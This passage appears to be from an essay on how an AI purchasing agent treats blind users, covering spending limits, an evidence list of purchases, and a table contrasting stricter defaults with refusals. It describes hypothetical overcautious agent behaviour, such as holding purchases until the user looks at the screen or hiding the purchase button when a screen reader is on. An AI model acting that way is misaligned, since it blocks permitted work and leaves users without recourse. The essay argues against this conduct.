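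The agent can reduce this problem by giving users better evidence, such as an accessible list of purchases that shows what the user asked for beside what the agent bought and marks every detail the agent chose itself. A user who finds two wrong dates in a month has a good reason to lower the limit. The starting limit also matters, because many people will never change it. The agent can base it on the price and the refund terms, and use the same one for everybody.

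### A stricter default and a refusal

A stricter default is something the user can change or override, whereas a refusal leaves them no way to go ahead. The difference depends on whether this particular user can do what the agent asks:

| Agent's behaviour | What a blind user can do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reads out the refund terms before any purchase over $50 | Change the limit or skip the reading | Stricter default |
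| Holds the purchase and lists the details it can't make readable | Approve it anyway, try another site or call a helper | Stricter default |
| Holds the purchase until the user looks at the screen | Nothing | Refusal |
| Hides the purchase button when a screen reader is on | Nothing, and they may not know it exists | Hidden refusal |

Belanger thought Facebook should have told VoiceOver users that the avatar tool wasn't accessible and let them continue anyway or go back. An agent could do the same when a fare's conditions are in an inaccessible PDF: "Your screen reader can't read the fare conditions. I can read you a summary, look for this flight on another site, hold it while you call someone, or book it now."

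An agent may still be justified in refusing some actions. For example, if an email would expose a colleague's medical details, the user can't accept that risk on the colleague's behalf. In such cases, the agent should apply the same rule to sighted users.

When only the user's own money is at risk, a refusal can cost more than the mistake it prevents. In the earlier study, blind users took about three minutes longer to do a task without the agent, and that time is worth almost $6. If the same is true for the Denver ticket, refusing costs more than booking after a spoken summary, which costs $4. For the $2,000 transfer, the total loss with a summary is $25, so the agent should strongly recommend the bank's own app if the user's screen reader works with it. It should explain why, then make the transfer if the user still wants it to.
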